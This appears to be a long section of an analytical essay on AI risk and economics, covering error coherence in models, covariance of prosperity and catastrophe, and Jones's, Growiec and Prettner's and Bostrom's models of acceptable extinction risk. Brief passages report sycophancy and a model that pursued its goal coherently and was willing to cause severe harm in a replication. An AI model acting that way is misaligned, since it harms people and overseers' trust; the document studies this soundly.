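These results are now mainly of historical interest. The strongest models in the sample were from the generation of Llama 3 70B, which could not have spent 30 hours attacking a network. With only 26 models, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.2, so the jailbreak correlation could easily be due to chance, though the sycophancy correlation is unlikely to be. A correlation across models also does not show that capability caused the behavior, because the larger models may have had more training on what people like to hear. The Claude results from 2026 suggest that developers can reverse such a trend when they work on it.

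### How errors change with scale and difficulty

Whether a model errs at random or in a consistent direction also matters, because a system that blunders is less likely to take over than one that steadily pursues the wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving models the same question repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and dividing their error into two parts:

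error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error due to variance. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes follow no consistent pattern.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but it also held when they compared long and short attempts at the same question.

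Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, errors became more coherent with size on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward a goal. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

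Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even when the model makes fewer random errors in total. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, and a larger one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3. The larger model's incoherence is 75 percent, compared with 40 percent for the small model, although it makes fewer errors of both kinds.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. If so, misalignment danger would rise more slowly with capability than many people fear, although accidents would still become more harmful as models took on more important work. Averaging several answers reduces variance, but a model acting in the world often can't do this because it can't undo a step and try again.

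Their evidence comes mostly from tasks with a correct answer, where they believe the training objective was close to what developers intended. They warn that if training rewards the wrong thing, bias could dominate as models improve. Mythos 5's pursuit of the flag looks more like bias than like a hot mess. It worked coherently for hours toward its assigned goal, and in the replication it was willing to cause severe harm in most runs. If each run counts as 1 when the model causes harm and 0 when it doesn't, a rate of 80 percent gives a squared bias of 0.64 and a variance of 0.16, so only a fifth of the error is random.

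The 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2 could reflect random or consistent failures. If the model had a 3.1 percent chance of breaking the rules in every scenario, then by the same calculation 97 percent of its error would be random. If it always broke them in 3.1 percent of the scenarios and never in the others, none of its error would be random. The second case is more worrying because every copy of the model would fail whenever such a situation arose, and the damage could be very large if those situations were the ones with the most at stake. Researchers could tell the two cases apart by running each scenario many times.

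## Expected value when benefit and harm depend on each other

Multiplying average prosperity by the average chance of survival overstates expected value if the richest futures are also the most dangerous. How much this matters depends on how much better it is to be very rich than fairly rich, and on which decision the calculation is meant to support.

### The covariance identity

Let B be the potential prosperity of a possible future and q the chance of catastrophe in that future. If a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, a future is worth B(1 − q) on average, and the expected value across all futures is

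E[B(1 − q)] = E[B] − E[Bq].

By the definition of covariance, E[Bq] = E[B] × E[q] + Cov(B, q). Substituting this gives

E[B(1 − q)] = E[B](1 − E[q]) − Cov(B, q).

E[B] is average potential prosperity, and 1 − E[q] is the overall chance of avoiding a catastrophe. Their product equals the expected value if prosperity and danger are uncorrelated, and the covariance corrects it if they are correlated. When the covariance is positive, catastrophe tends to be more likely in futures with more potential prosperity, so the expected value is lower than the product. The identity holds for any number of futures, and B can stand for any measure of how good a future is.

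In the earlier example, the low-capability future has a probability of 0.6, potential consumption of 1.5 and a 1 percent risk, while the high-capability future has a probability of 0.4, potential consumption of 10 and a 20 percent risk. Suppose first that value is proportional to consumption, so that being ten times as rich is ten times as good. Average potential consumption is 4.9 and the overall chance of survival is 0.914, so an analyst who assumes independence gets

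4.9 × 0.914 ≈ 4.48.

The true value keeps each future's prosperity together with its own risk:

0.6 × 1.5 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 10 × 0.80 ≈ 4.09.

The gap of 0.39 is the covariance. It is less than a tenth of the total but almost half of E[Bq], the prosperity that people should expect to lose to catastrophe. That expected loss is 0.81, and an analyst who assumes independence would estimate it at 0.42. This error barely changes the estimate of how good the future looks, but it matters a lot when deciding how much to spend on prevention.

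### Why the correction almost vanishes with bounded utility

Most economists assume that extra consumption matters less to people who already have a lot. The function u(c) = 7 − 1/c, which follows from Jones's assumptions when γ is 2, has this property. Utility stays below 7 however much a person consumes, and death has a utility of zero.

Potential utility is then 6.33 in the low-capability future and 6.90 in the high-capability one. Raising consumption from 1.5 to 10 times today's level adds only 0.57, while extinction in either future would remove more than 6. Assuming independence now gives an expected utility of 6.56 × 0.914 ≈ 5.996, compared with the true value of 5.970. The covariance has shrunk to 0.026 in magnitude, less than half a percent of the total.

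The risks have not changed, and the correlation coefficient between potential utility and catastrophe is still 0.33, as it was for consumption. A correlation between prosperity and danger can therefore be as strong as Jones suspects and still make almost no difference to expected value, if people in the rich future are not much better off than people in the other one.

### A policy that makes highly capable AI more likely

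People choose between actions and can't choose the expected value of the future as a whole, so the more useful test is whether an analyst gets the effect of an action right. Suppose a government subsidizes AI research, which raises the probability of the high-capability future from 0.4 to 0.5 without changing the risk within either future. The average risk rises from 8.6 to 10.5 percent because the more dangerous future has become more likely.

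| How the analyst treats risk | Effect if value is proportional to consumption | Effect with bounded utility |
|---|---|---|
| Gives each future its own risk (correct) | +0.65 | −0.075 |
| Holds average risk at 8.6% | +0.78 | +0.052 |
| Lets average risk rise to 10.5%, then multiplies the averages | +0.67 | −0.074 |

With bounded utility, the subsidy moves 10 percentage points of probability from a future worth 6.33 × 0.99 = 6.27 to one worth 6.90 × 0.80 = 5.52, which lowers expected utility by 0.075. That is about as bad as a 7 percent cut in consumption for someone at today's standard of living. An analyst who treats the risk as fixed at 8.6 percent would count only the likely gain in wealth and recommend the subsidy, even though it does harm.

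In the last row, the analyst still ignores the covariance but lets the average risk respond to the subsidy, and the error almost disappears. The covariance was 0.026 before the subsidy and is 0.027 after it, so leaving it out of both calculations barely affects the difference between them. About 99 percent of the original error came from ignoring the subsidy's effect on the average risk. When value is proportional to consumption, that share is still 87 percent.

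An economist who applies the same extinction probability to every growth scenario should therefore worry less about ignoring the correlation than about assuming that policies to speed up AI don't change that probability.

### A measure that makes highly capable AI safer

The covariance matters more for actions that work only in some futures. Suppose a safety measure halves the risk of catastrophe in the high-capability future, from 20 to 10 percent, and does nothing in the other future. Since the high-capability future has a probability of 0.4, the measure reduces the overall probability of catastrophe by 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04.

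If value is proportional to consumption, each catastrophe the measure prevents saves a future worth 10, so the measure is worth 0.04 × 10 = 0.40. An analyst who assumes independence multiplies 0.04 by average prosperity, 4.9, and gets 0.20, half the true value, because this ignores that the measure protects the rich future. With bounded utility, the true value is 0.276 and assuming independence gives 0.262. The gap is smaller because people in either future have about equally good lives to lose.

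More generally, if r is the amount by which a measure reduces the risk in each future, its value is

E[Br] = E[B] × E[r] + Cov(B, r).

The relevant covariance is now between prosperity and the reduction in risk. It would be zero for a measure that lowered the risk by half a percentage point in both futures, so multiplying the averages would value that measure correctly.

Climate economists have studied a similar pattern. Dietz, Gollier and Kessler (2018), in *The Climate Beta*, estimated how the benefits of cutting emissions vary with future consumption. They found that for horizons of up to about a hundred years, the two rise almost in proportion, mainly because of uncertainty about technological progress. Cutting emissions therefore brings the largest benefits in futures where people are already rich, and does not insure them against being poor. This justifies discounting the benefits more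 heavily, but it also makes the expected benefits larger, and Dietz and colleagues conclude that the increase outweighs the heavier discounting.

Like cutting emissions, the safety measure has its largest benefit in the rich future, and this raises its expected value on balance, though only slightly when utility is bounded. The comparison is imperfect because cutting emissions mostly gives rich people more consumption, which they value less as they get richer. Preventing extinction saves their lives, so the safety measure keeps nearly all its value however rich they are.

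### Statistical independence and causal separability

The statement that benefit and harm are independent can mean two things. It can mean that they are statistically independent, so learning how prosperous a future is would not change anyone's estimate of its danger. It can also mean that they are causally separable, so a policy that changes prosperity does not change danger. Multiplying the averages of prosperity and danger gives the average of their product only if the two are uncorrelated, which statistical independence guarantees. Holding the risk fixed while evaluating a policy requires causal separability.

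Prosperity and risk can be statistically independent even when they are not causally separable. For someone certain that the high-capability future is coming, neither the expected prosperity nor the 20 percent risk varies, so their covariance is zero. If a treaty created a one-in-ten chance of the low-capability future, it would cut the average risk to 18.1 percent and, with bounded utility, raise expected value by 0.075. An analyst who held the risk at 20 percent would instead calculate a loss of 0.045.

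Prosperity and danger can also be correlated across futures when a policy affects only prosperity. For example, a tax reform unrelated to AI might raise potential consumption by a tenth in both futures without affecting the risk in either. The analyst could then safely keep both risks unchanged in the calculation.

Even when two dangers are statistically independent and reducing one has no effect on the other, it may be wrong to evaluate the policies against them separately. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows this with two catastrophes that are certain to happen at a future date unless society prevents them. Each would halve consumption at that date. Utility is −1/c, so γ is again 2. Society would give up as much as 40 percent of its consumption, both now and later, to prevent one of them. Suppose preventing each one actually costs 35 percent. Each project then passes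 an ordinary cost-benefit test, yet total welfare is −5 if society does nothing, −4.62 if it prevents one catastrophe and −4.73 if it prevents both. Paying for the first project makes society poorer, so it feels each further sacrifice more. The second project is then worth only 33 percent of the remaining consumption, which is less than its cost.

In Martin and Pindyck's general model, catastrophes arrive at random and independently of one another. If w is the largest share of consumption that society would give up to prevent a catastrophe, and τ is the share that prevention actually costs, then for γ = 2 they define

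benefit b = 1/(1 − w) − 1, and cost k = 1/(1 − τ) − 1.

Society should choose the set of catastrophes to prevent that maximizes

(1 + the sum of the b's) / (the product of the (1 + k)'s).

The benefits of preventing catastrophes add up, while the costs multiply. In one example, the first catastrophe has a benefit of b = 1 and a cost of k = 0.5, and two others each have b = 0.6 and k = 0.25. Preventing only the first scores 2/1.5 = 1.33, better than preventing only one of the others. Preventing all three scores 1.37, but preventing the second and third and accepting the first scores 1.41. A government that began with the most valuable single project would therefore never reach the best plan. The ordinary cost-benefit test works again if γ is 1, because each decision can then be made separately.

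Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven real threats, though they call their inputs for several of them speculative. All seven pass the ordinary test. With γ = 2, society should prevent five and accept earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With γ = 4, it should prevent the climate catastrophe but accept bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes.

Some of the seven threats would kill people, and Martin and Pindyck convert those deaths into an equivalent loss of consumption. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2019) instead treats deaths as a separate loss, using pandemics that kill people but leave the survivors' consumption unchanged. They estimate that preventing pandemics is worth more than 10 percent of annual consumption. A good part of that value comes from the background threat of economic disasters, even though the two kinds of event occur independently in the model.

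The AI policies also interact, but for a different reason. With bounded utility, the subsidy alone changes expected value by −0.075 and the safety measure alone by +0.276, which add up to +0.201. The actual combined effect is +0.270, because once the high-capability future is safer, making it more likely lowers expected value by only 0.006. Anyone evaluating the subsidy therefore has to specify what safety work will accompany it.

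When one policy would prevent both nuclear and biological terrorism, Martin and Pindyck treat the two as a single catastrophe whose damage can take either form. They also extend their model to "bonanzas", projects such as basic research that make good events more likely. A single transformative AI project could bring a bonanza or a catastrophe, so by the same reasoning an analyst should evaluate the two as a bundle.

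Correlation can also affect which kind of rule works best. Stavins (1996), in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, argued that uncertainty about the benefits of reducing pollution can reverse the choice between putting a price on pollution and limiting its quantity, if the costs are also uncertain and correlated with the benefits. Environmental economists had long believed that uncertainty about benefits was irrelevant to this choice. Stranlund (2015), in *A Note on Correlated Uncertainty and Hybrid Environmental Policies*, found that such a correlation also changes the conditions under which a simple emissions tax is the best policy. A tax lets companies pollute more when cutting pollution is expensive, which is harmful if pollution does the most damage at those times. A fee on training powerful AI models might have the same weakness, which a fixed limit would avoid. Companies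 would be most willing to pay the fee when the models were most valuable, and if Jones is right, that is when the models would be most dangerous.

### When independence is harmless

With two futures, multiplying averages is nearly correct if one future is almost certain, if the futures are about equally dangerous, or if they are about equally good. Bounded utility makes them about equally good whenever even the poorer future is comfortable. It would not do so if people in the low-capability future were severely poor, because utility falls steeply at low consumption.

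Ignoring the covariance is also fairly safe when comparing two actions that leave it about the same, as the subsidy did. Ignoring it is unsafe for measures aimed at the most capable systems, if the analyst thinks much greater wealth would make life much better. The analyst cannot ignore an action's own effect on the risk in any of these cases.

### Expected value with guessed probabilities

The subsidy results are given to two or three digits, but nobody knows the inputs that precisely. Growiec and Prettner cite experts whose estimates of extinction risk run from zero to almost 100 percent. A joint calculation needs estimates for the separate steps in their tree, but they know of no expert estimates for these. Jones calls the annual risks in his simplest model "completely made up" and uses them only to illustrate the trade-offs.

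A more informative question is how far an input would have to move to change the recommendation. With bounded utility, the subsidy breaks even when the risk in the high-capability future is about 9 percent rather than 20 percent. Informed people disagree about whether the risk is above or below that level, so we can't tell from this example whether such a subsidy is wise. If value is proportional to consumption, the subsidy is worthwhile unless the risk exceeds 85 percent.

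The recommendation is less sensitive to the value of life. The constant 7 in the utility function makes a year of life at today's standard worth six years of consumption. The subsidy would break even if a year of life were worth only about two years of consumption. Martin and Pindyck report that most estimates of the value of a life lie between three and ten times lifetime consumption.

A single expected value also leaves out what people could gain by learning more. Suppose the risk in the high-capability future is equally likely to be 5 or 35 percent. The average is still 20 percent, so the subsidy still has an expected effect of −0.075, but its effect would be +0.029 in the first case and −0.179 in the second. A government that could learn which case was true and pay the subsidy only in the first would expect to gain about 0.014. Waiting for better evidence could therefore turn a harmful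 policy into a slightly beneficial one, provided the evidence arrives before the capability does.

Some economists doubt that expected value is the right tool for such decisions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to build advanced AI, cites work by Martin Weitzman and by Christian Gollier and colleagues to support aggressive precaution when uncertainty about a catastrophe is deep, because standard expected-utility calculations then fail. This can happen when possible losses have no limit, so that a tiny and unknowable probability dominates the result. The two-future example avoids the problem by assuming that nothing is worse than extinction and that extinction counts as zero. That should not reassure anyone who thinks that extinction is far worse than the loss of the lives it cuts short, or that some futures would be worse than extinction.

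*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) recommends reporting expected benefit and exposure to severe harm side by side, since a single score can conceal an irreversible risk. For the subsidy, this would mean reporting that average potential consumption rises from 4.9 to 5.75 times today's level and that the chance of extinction rises from 8.6 to 10.5 percent. Readers could then decide for themselves how much the extra consumption is worth.

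## How much extinction risk faster growth could justify

To decide how much risk to accept for extra consumption, people need a rate of exchange between consumption and survival. Jones derives this rate from the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from how people trade money against small risks of death. He starts from about $10 million for a 40-year-old American who might live another 40 years, or $250,000 per year of life. Consumption per person is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

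*The A.I. Dilemma* uses this number in both of its models. In one, society decides how long to run a risky AI, and in the other, it decides once whether to use the AI at all.

### How long to run a risky AI

While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and humanity faces a hazard rate δ, the probability per year of extinction given that it has not happened yet. If c₀ is consumption today, then after T years people consume

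c = c₀ × e^(gT),

and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Jones simplifies by assuming that all the growth and all the risk arrive immediately, after which any survivors consume c forever. Suppose N people each get utility u(c) per year, death has a utility of zero, and society discounts the future at a rate ρ. Expected welfare is then

e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c).

Running the AI slightly longer brings both a loss and a gain. Per year, the loss is δ × u(c), the chance of extinction times the utility that extinction would destroy. The gain is g × c × u′(c), because consumption rises by g × c and each extra unit adds the marginal utility u′(c). Population and discounting multiply both sides equally, so they cancel. The best time to stop is when

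δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c),

or, after dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c),

v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is 6 today and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and benefit less from extra consumption. Society should run the AI until a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption.

Jones assumes growth of 10 percent a year, five times the historical American average. The results depend on γ, the risk aversion coefficient, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

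| γ | Extinction risk per year | Years of running the AI | Consumption afterwards (today = 1) | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 2% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At a risk of 2 percent a year, g/δ is 5. The value of a year of life is already 6, so society should stop immediately. The same is true for any risk above 10/6, or about 1.7 percent a year, regardless of γ. Below that threshold, how long society should continue depends on γ, and differs greatly between γ = 1 and γ = 2.

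The total risk that society should accept depends on growth (g) and annual risk (δ) only through their ratio. If a more capable AI tripled both, people would stop using it at the same level of consumption, after taking the same total risk in a third of the time. So if danger rises in proportion to growth across possible futures, a more capable AI does not justify more total risk. Even if growth tripled and the annual risk stayed at 1 percent, the acceptable total risk for γ = 2 would rise only from 4.4 to 4.8 percent.

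### The ceiling on well-being

The results for γ = 1 and γ = 2 differ so much because of the shape of the utility function, a standard one in economics:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), or u(c) = ū + ln c if γ = 1.

The constant ū makes life better than death. Jones sets today's consumption to 1 and chooses ū so that a year of life is worth 6. With γ = 1, a year of life is worth 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when consumption is about 55 times today's level (e⁴ ≈ 55), roughly the gap between the United States and the least developed countries today. With γ = 2, it is worth 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 percent higher than today.

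When γ is greater than 1, c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ) is negative and rises toward zero as consumption grows, so utility can never exceed ū. With γ = 2, ū is 7, so utility is 7 − 1/c, the bounded function from the subsidy example, and the average American today has a utility of 6. When γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, and enough consumption can outweigh any risk short of certain death.

Most estimates of individual risk aversion are above 1, so Growiec and Prettner consider such values realistic. But nobody has observed people choosing between today's consumption and a thousand times as much, so the ceiling is an extrapolation.

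The value of a year of life also depends on how much a person consumes. With γ = 2, it is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average, and 13 to someone who consumes twice the average. At a risk of 1 percent a year, the poorer person would want to run the AI for more than 11 years, accepting a total risk of 11 percent, while the richer one would not want to run it at all. Jones expects people in the poorest countries to be more willing to accept the risk for the same reason. But his formula can't be applied to them, because it implies that life is worse than death for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year.

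### A one-time gamble

The model of a single decision is more realistic about growth, because consumption rises by 2 percent a year even without the AI. Using the AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. If humanity survives, growth is faster from then on, and people may also live longer. The AI is worth using if the risk is below

1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with successful AI).

Welfare is the discounted utility of everyone who will ever live, per person alive today. With γ = 2 it equals

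7/d − 1/(d + g),

where d is the effective discount rate, which is society's discount rate minus the birth rate plus the mortality rate. More births make the future count for more because there will be more people in it. Jones assumes a mortality rate of 1 percent and an effective discount rate of 2 percent. Welfare without AI is therefore 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325. The table applies the formula to several kinds of successful AI. Jones reports all of these cutoffs except the one for lower mortality alone.

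| What successful AI brings (γ = 2) | Welfare | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 342 | 4.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 350 | 7.1% |
| Half the mortality, 2% growth | 438 | 26% |
| Half the mortality, 10% growth | 458 | 29% |
| Half the mortality, infinite consumption | 467 | 30% |

With γ = 3, the cutoff for extinction risk is 1.9 percent for 10 percent growth and 2.6 percent for infinite consumption. With γ just above 1, they are 35 and 93 percent. With γ of 1 or less, infinite consumption would justify any risk below 100 percent, a conclusion that Jones finds unappealing.

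Suppose society could choose between an AI that brings 10 percent growth and a more capable one that brings infinite consumption. With γ = 2, choosing the more capable AI would justify at most an additional 2.4 percent chance of extinction (1 − 342/350). If danger rises with capability even modestly, society should prefer the less capable system.

In an extension of Jones's paper (2024), Tom Houlden objects that the ceiling itself could rise, a point he credits to the economist Philip Trammell. Someone with infinite wealth a thousand years ago could not have bought today's medicines or electronics, so new products may allow a better life than any amount of the old ones. If AI's inventions raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, infinite consumption would justify a risk of about 19 percent instead of 7.1. AI is more likely than most technologies to produce such inventions, so this is a serious gap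 in the case for caution.

### Why longer lives change the answer

Halving mortality from 1 to 0.5 percent a year raises life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years. This justifies far more extinction risk than infinite consumption does because lower mortality and extinction risk are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units". An extra year of life adds a whole year's utility, about 6 or 7 units, while extra consumption can add at most 1 unit to a year people would have lived anyway.

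Caring more about the future lowers the acceptable extinction risk if AI only raises consumption, but raises it if AI also lengthens lives. In the first case, ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling on utility anyway, so AI only gets them there sooner, while extinction loses the whole future. When Jones lowers the effective discount rate from 2 to 0.55 percent, the cutoff for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, and it approaches zero as the rate does. But if AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the cutoff from 30 to 91 percent, because the many later generations who would live longer then count almost fully.

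Part of this benefit goes to people who would not otherwise exist. The birth rate stays the same in the model, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. Jones shows that even if the same number of people were born each year and AI doubled their lifespans, a planner who did not discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50 percent. But the acceptable risk does depend on how much additional people count. harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, supposes that AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year and finds an acceptable risk of 52 percent. If each additional person adds less to welfare than the one before, the acceptable risk falls to 36 percent under one assumption and 8 percent under a stricter one.

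The mortality argument also assumes that people need the risky AI to live longer. If specialized medical tools could halve mortality without it, welfare without the risky AI would be 438, and the cutoff for 10 percent growth would drop from 29 percent to about 4 percent.

### Why Growiec and Prettner's limits are so much lower

Growiec and Prettner also use bounded utility, yet in their main case they would accept hardly any risk. They assume growth of 30 percent a year if AI goes well, immediate extinction if it is misaligned, a discount rate of 3 percent and γ = 1.5. The highest acceptable probability of extinction in their table is 0.0028, or 0.28 percent. (They write "0.0028%" in one sentence, apparently by mistake, since they later give 0.28 percent.) With γ = 2, the highest acceptable probability is about 0.001 percent, or one in 87,000.

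The difference from Jones comes almost entirely from how close they assume people already are to the ceiling. Their utility function, with γ above 1, is

u(C) = (1 − C^(1−γ)) / (γ − 1),

where C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive. Utility is zero at subsistence, and the ceiling is 1/(γ − 1). Nothing in this function is set to match the value of a statistical life, so the result depends heavily on the starting value of C.

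Growiec and Prettner start from today's consumption, which we can work out from their results. With γ = 2 and their other assumptions, the highest acceptable risk is about 0.54 divided by starting consumption, so a risk of 0.0000115 implies starting consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence. Their results for γ = 1 and γ = 1.5 imply the same level. With γ = 2, people at that level already have 99.998 percent of the highest possible utility, compared with 86 percent in Jones's model.

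The table shows what this implies for the value of a year of life, and the acceptable risk if that value were 6 and everything else stayed the same.

| γ | Acceptable risk in Growiec and Prettner's table | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Acceptable risk if that value were 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

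For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, these values imply that a year of life is worth $17 million with γ = 1.5 and almost $1.9 billion with γ = 2. People's actual choices imply a value closer to $250,000. The number 47,000 also looks like a rich country's annual consumption per person in dollars. Growiec and Prettner may therefore have entered dollars without dividing by the cost of subsistence. Skipping that step would be correct only if a person could survive on one dollar a year.

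Their limits of 0.28 and 0.001 percent are therefore not good evidence that society should reject almost any risk. With a value of life like Jones's, their other assumptions give limits of the same order as his. The same problem affects their result that fast growth would justify accepting certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after an AI takeover. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a loss 196 years away counts only 0.28 percent as much as the same loss today, so this result is nearly equivalent to the 0.28 percent limit. If a year of life were worth 6, the minimum delay would be about 63 years.

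Growiec and Prettner also write that more patient people would accept a higher immediate risk. Their table shows this for γ = 1, but for γ = 1.5 the acceptable risk falls from 0.28 to 0.08 percent as the discount rate falls from 3 to 0.2 percent. This decline agrees with Jones's result for AI that does not lengthen lives.

### Growing without the risky AI, or waiting for a safer one

Jones's model of how long to run the AI assumes that the economy doesn't grow while the AI is off, which overstates the benefit of running it. Houlden adds ordinary growth of 2 percent a year. With γ just above 1, AI growth of 10 percent and an annual extinction risk of 1 percent, the best running time falls from 37 to 15 years, and the total risk falls from 31 to 14 percent. With γ = 2 and a discount rate of 2 percent, the AI is no longer worth starting. Running it for a year would cause an expected welfare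 loss of 3.25 (1 percent of 325), while the eight extra percentage points of growth would add only 2.

Society may also be able to lower the risk by waiting. Jones acknowledges this and says calculations like his apply once the risk cannot fall any further. Houlden finds that a six-month pause that reduces the annual risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent could raise the discounted value of the future by up to 3.27 percent. But with strongly diminishing returns to consumption, the pause would lower that value slightly because it delays growth. Houlden first concluded that longer pauses were rarely worthwhile, but in August 2025 he reported an error in his code that had hidden some optimal pauses.

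The benefit of waiting depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and developing stronger models. The numbers come largely from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that automates all of software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent.

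Alternatively, the company could put all its computing power into safety research for a while and then follow the same development path later. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so after a year's delay, development work that would have taken half of it takes only an eighth. The company can use much of the rest for more safety research. Gan calculates that this plan could cut the risk to 8 percent while delaying development by no more than a year. Customers would lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. This result assumes that safety research is just productive enough for the plan to stay within a monthly limit on risk. If it is less productive, a year is too short.

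For γ = 2 and Jones's usual discount rate, infinite consumption and longer lives together could not justify a 75 percent extinction risk. Infinite consumption alone would not quite justify a risk of 8 percent, but it easily would if AI also halved mortality.

### Bostrom's case for launching fairly soon

The most permissive calculation comes from Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He counts only the interests of people alive today, all of whom will die without a great advance in medicine. He therefore compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, not to Russian roulette. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence could keep their mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when

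(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure gives the same weight to a year of life a thousand years from now as to next year. With a discount rate of 3 percent, the limit falls to about 44 percent. The limit also depends on age, and at the same discount rate it would be about 76 percent for people with ten years left to live and 34 percent for people with 60 years left.

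Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety work steadily reduces the risk. The table gives some of his results without discounting.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
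| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

About 2.5 percent of people die during each year of waiting, so waiting is worthwhile only while the fall in extinction risk saves more lives. According to Bostrom's formula, people should launch advanced AI once the risk has dropped to about 19 percent if safety work reduces it by 10 percent a year, or about 3 percent if it halves every year. Very slow safety progress also favors an early launch, because waiting then reduces the risk very little.

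In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up for a time once researchers can study the finished system. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. Medical progress that didn't come from the system would justify a longer wait. For example, if people expected the rate of age-related decline to drop by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to launch 50 years from now, because most of them would still be alive. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could move development to less careful countries or turn into a permanent ban, and he does not present his results as policy advice.

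Counting only existing people greatly raises the highest acceptable risk. Suppose that for every person alive today, 1,000 more would live for 80 years each if humanity survived. If their lives counted equally and AI did not change them, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97 to 1.7 percent. Bostrom leaves including future people for later work. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads him as mostly in favor of rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

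Commenters on the LessWrong version of Bostrom's paper added that even people who care only about those now alive want their children to be happy and the world not to end, as well as long lives for themselves. One reply was that concern for children is a reason to wait, but concern for aging parents is a reason to hurry.

### Extinction compared with separate deaths

In Jones's calculations, a 10 percent chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person has a 10 percent chance of dying either way. Jones notes that many people feel extinction is worse. Growiec and Prettner give an evolutionary reason for this. When individuals die separately, their children and other relatives survive, but nobody survives an extinction, so evolution should favor greater aversion to risks that everyone shares.

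This view fits easily into the model of a one-time gamble, where the highest acceptable risk is the gain from successful AI divided by the loss from extinction. If extinction is ten times as bad as the loss of welfare that Jones counts, every cutoff falls to a tenth. With γ = 2, the cutoff for 10 percent growth becomes 0.5 percent, and the cutoff for growth with half the mortality becomes 2.9 percent. A person who holds this view strongly can justify limits nearly as low as Growiec and Prettner's main result, but for a different reason.

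### Who takes the gamble

These calculations describe what a planner would choose for everyone. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make the actual decision. They suspect that these people are unusually willing to risk extinction, and that competition may push them to accept even more risk. If so, a low γ could describe their decision well even if the public's is higher.

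Leaders can accept more risk than the public should want without being reckless. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Damon Binder was surprised to find that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and he concluded that people who value only their own survival should accept even more. Humanity can wait for a safer system as long as the background risk of extinction is low, but each individual is aging. Suppose safety work reduces the risk from AI by 10 percent a year, and humanity faces a background extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, which a successful launch would end. A planner concerned only with humanity's survival would wait until the risk from AI had fallen to about 0.9 percent, compared with 19 percent for Bostrom's existing people. If the risk started at 20 percent, the planner would wait 29 years, and the existing people would wait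 eight months.

Binder concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Under Bostrom's other assumptions, a developer who cares only about personal survival, discounts the future at 3 percent and expects no further progress on safety would launch at any risk below 44 percent. A new technique that cut the risk from 60 to 40 percent would make the developer willing to launch, and humanity's risk from that system would rise from zero to 40 percent.

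## Models in which growth itself changes the risk

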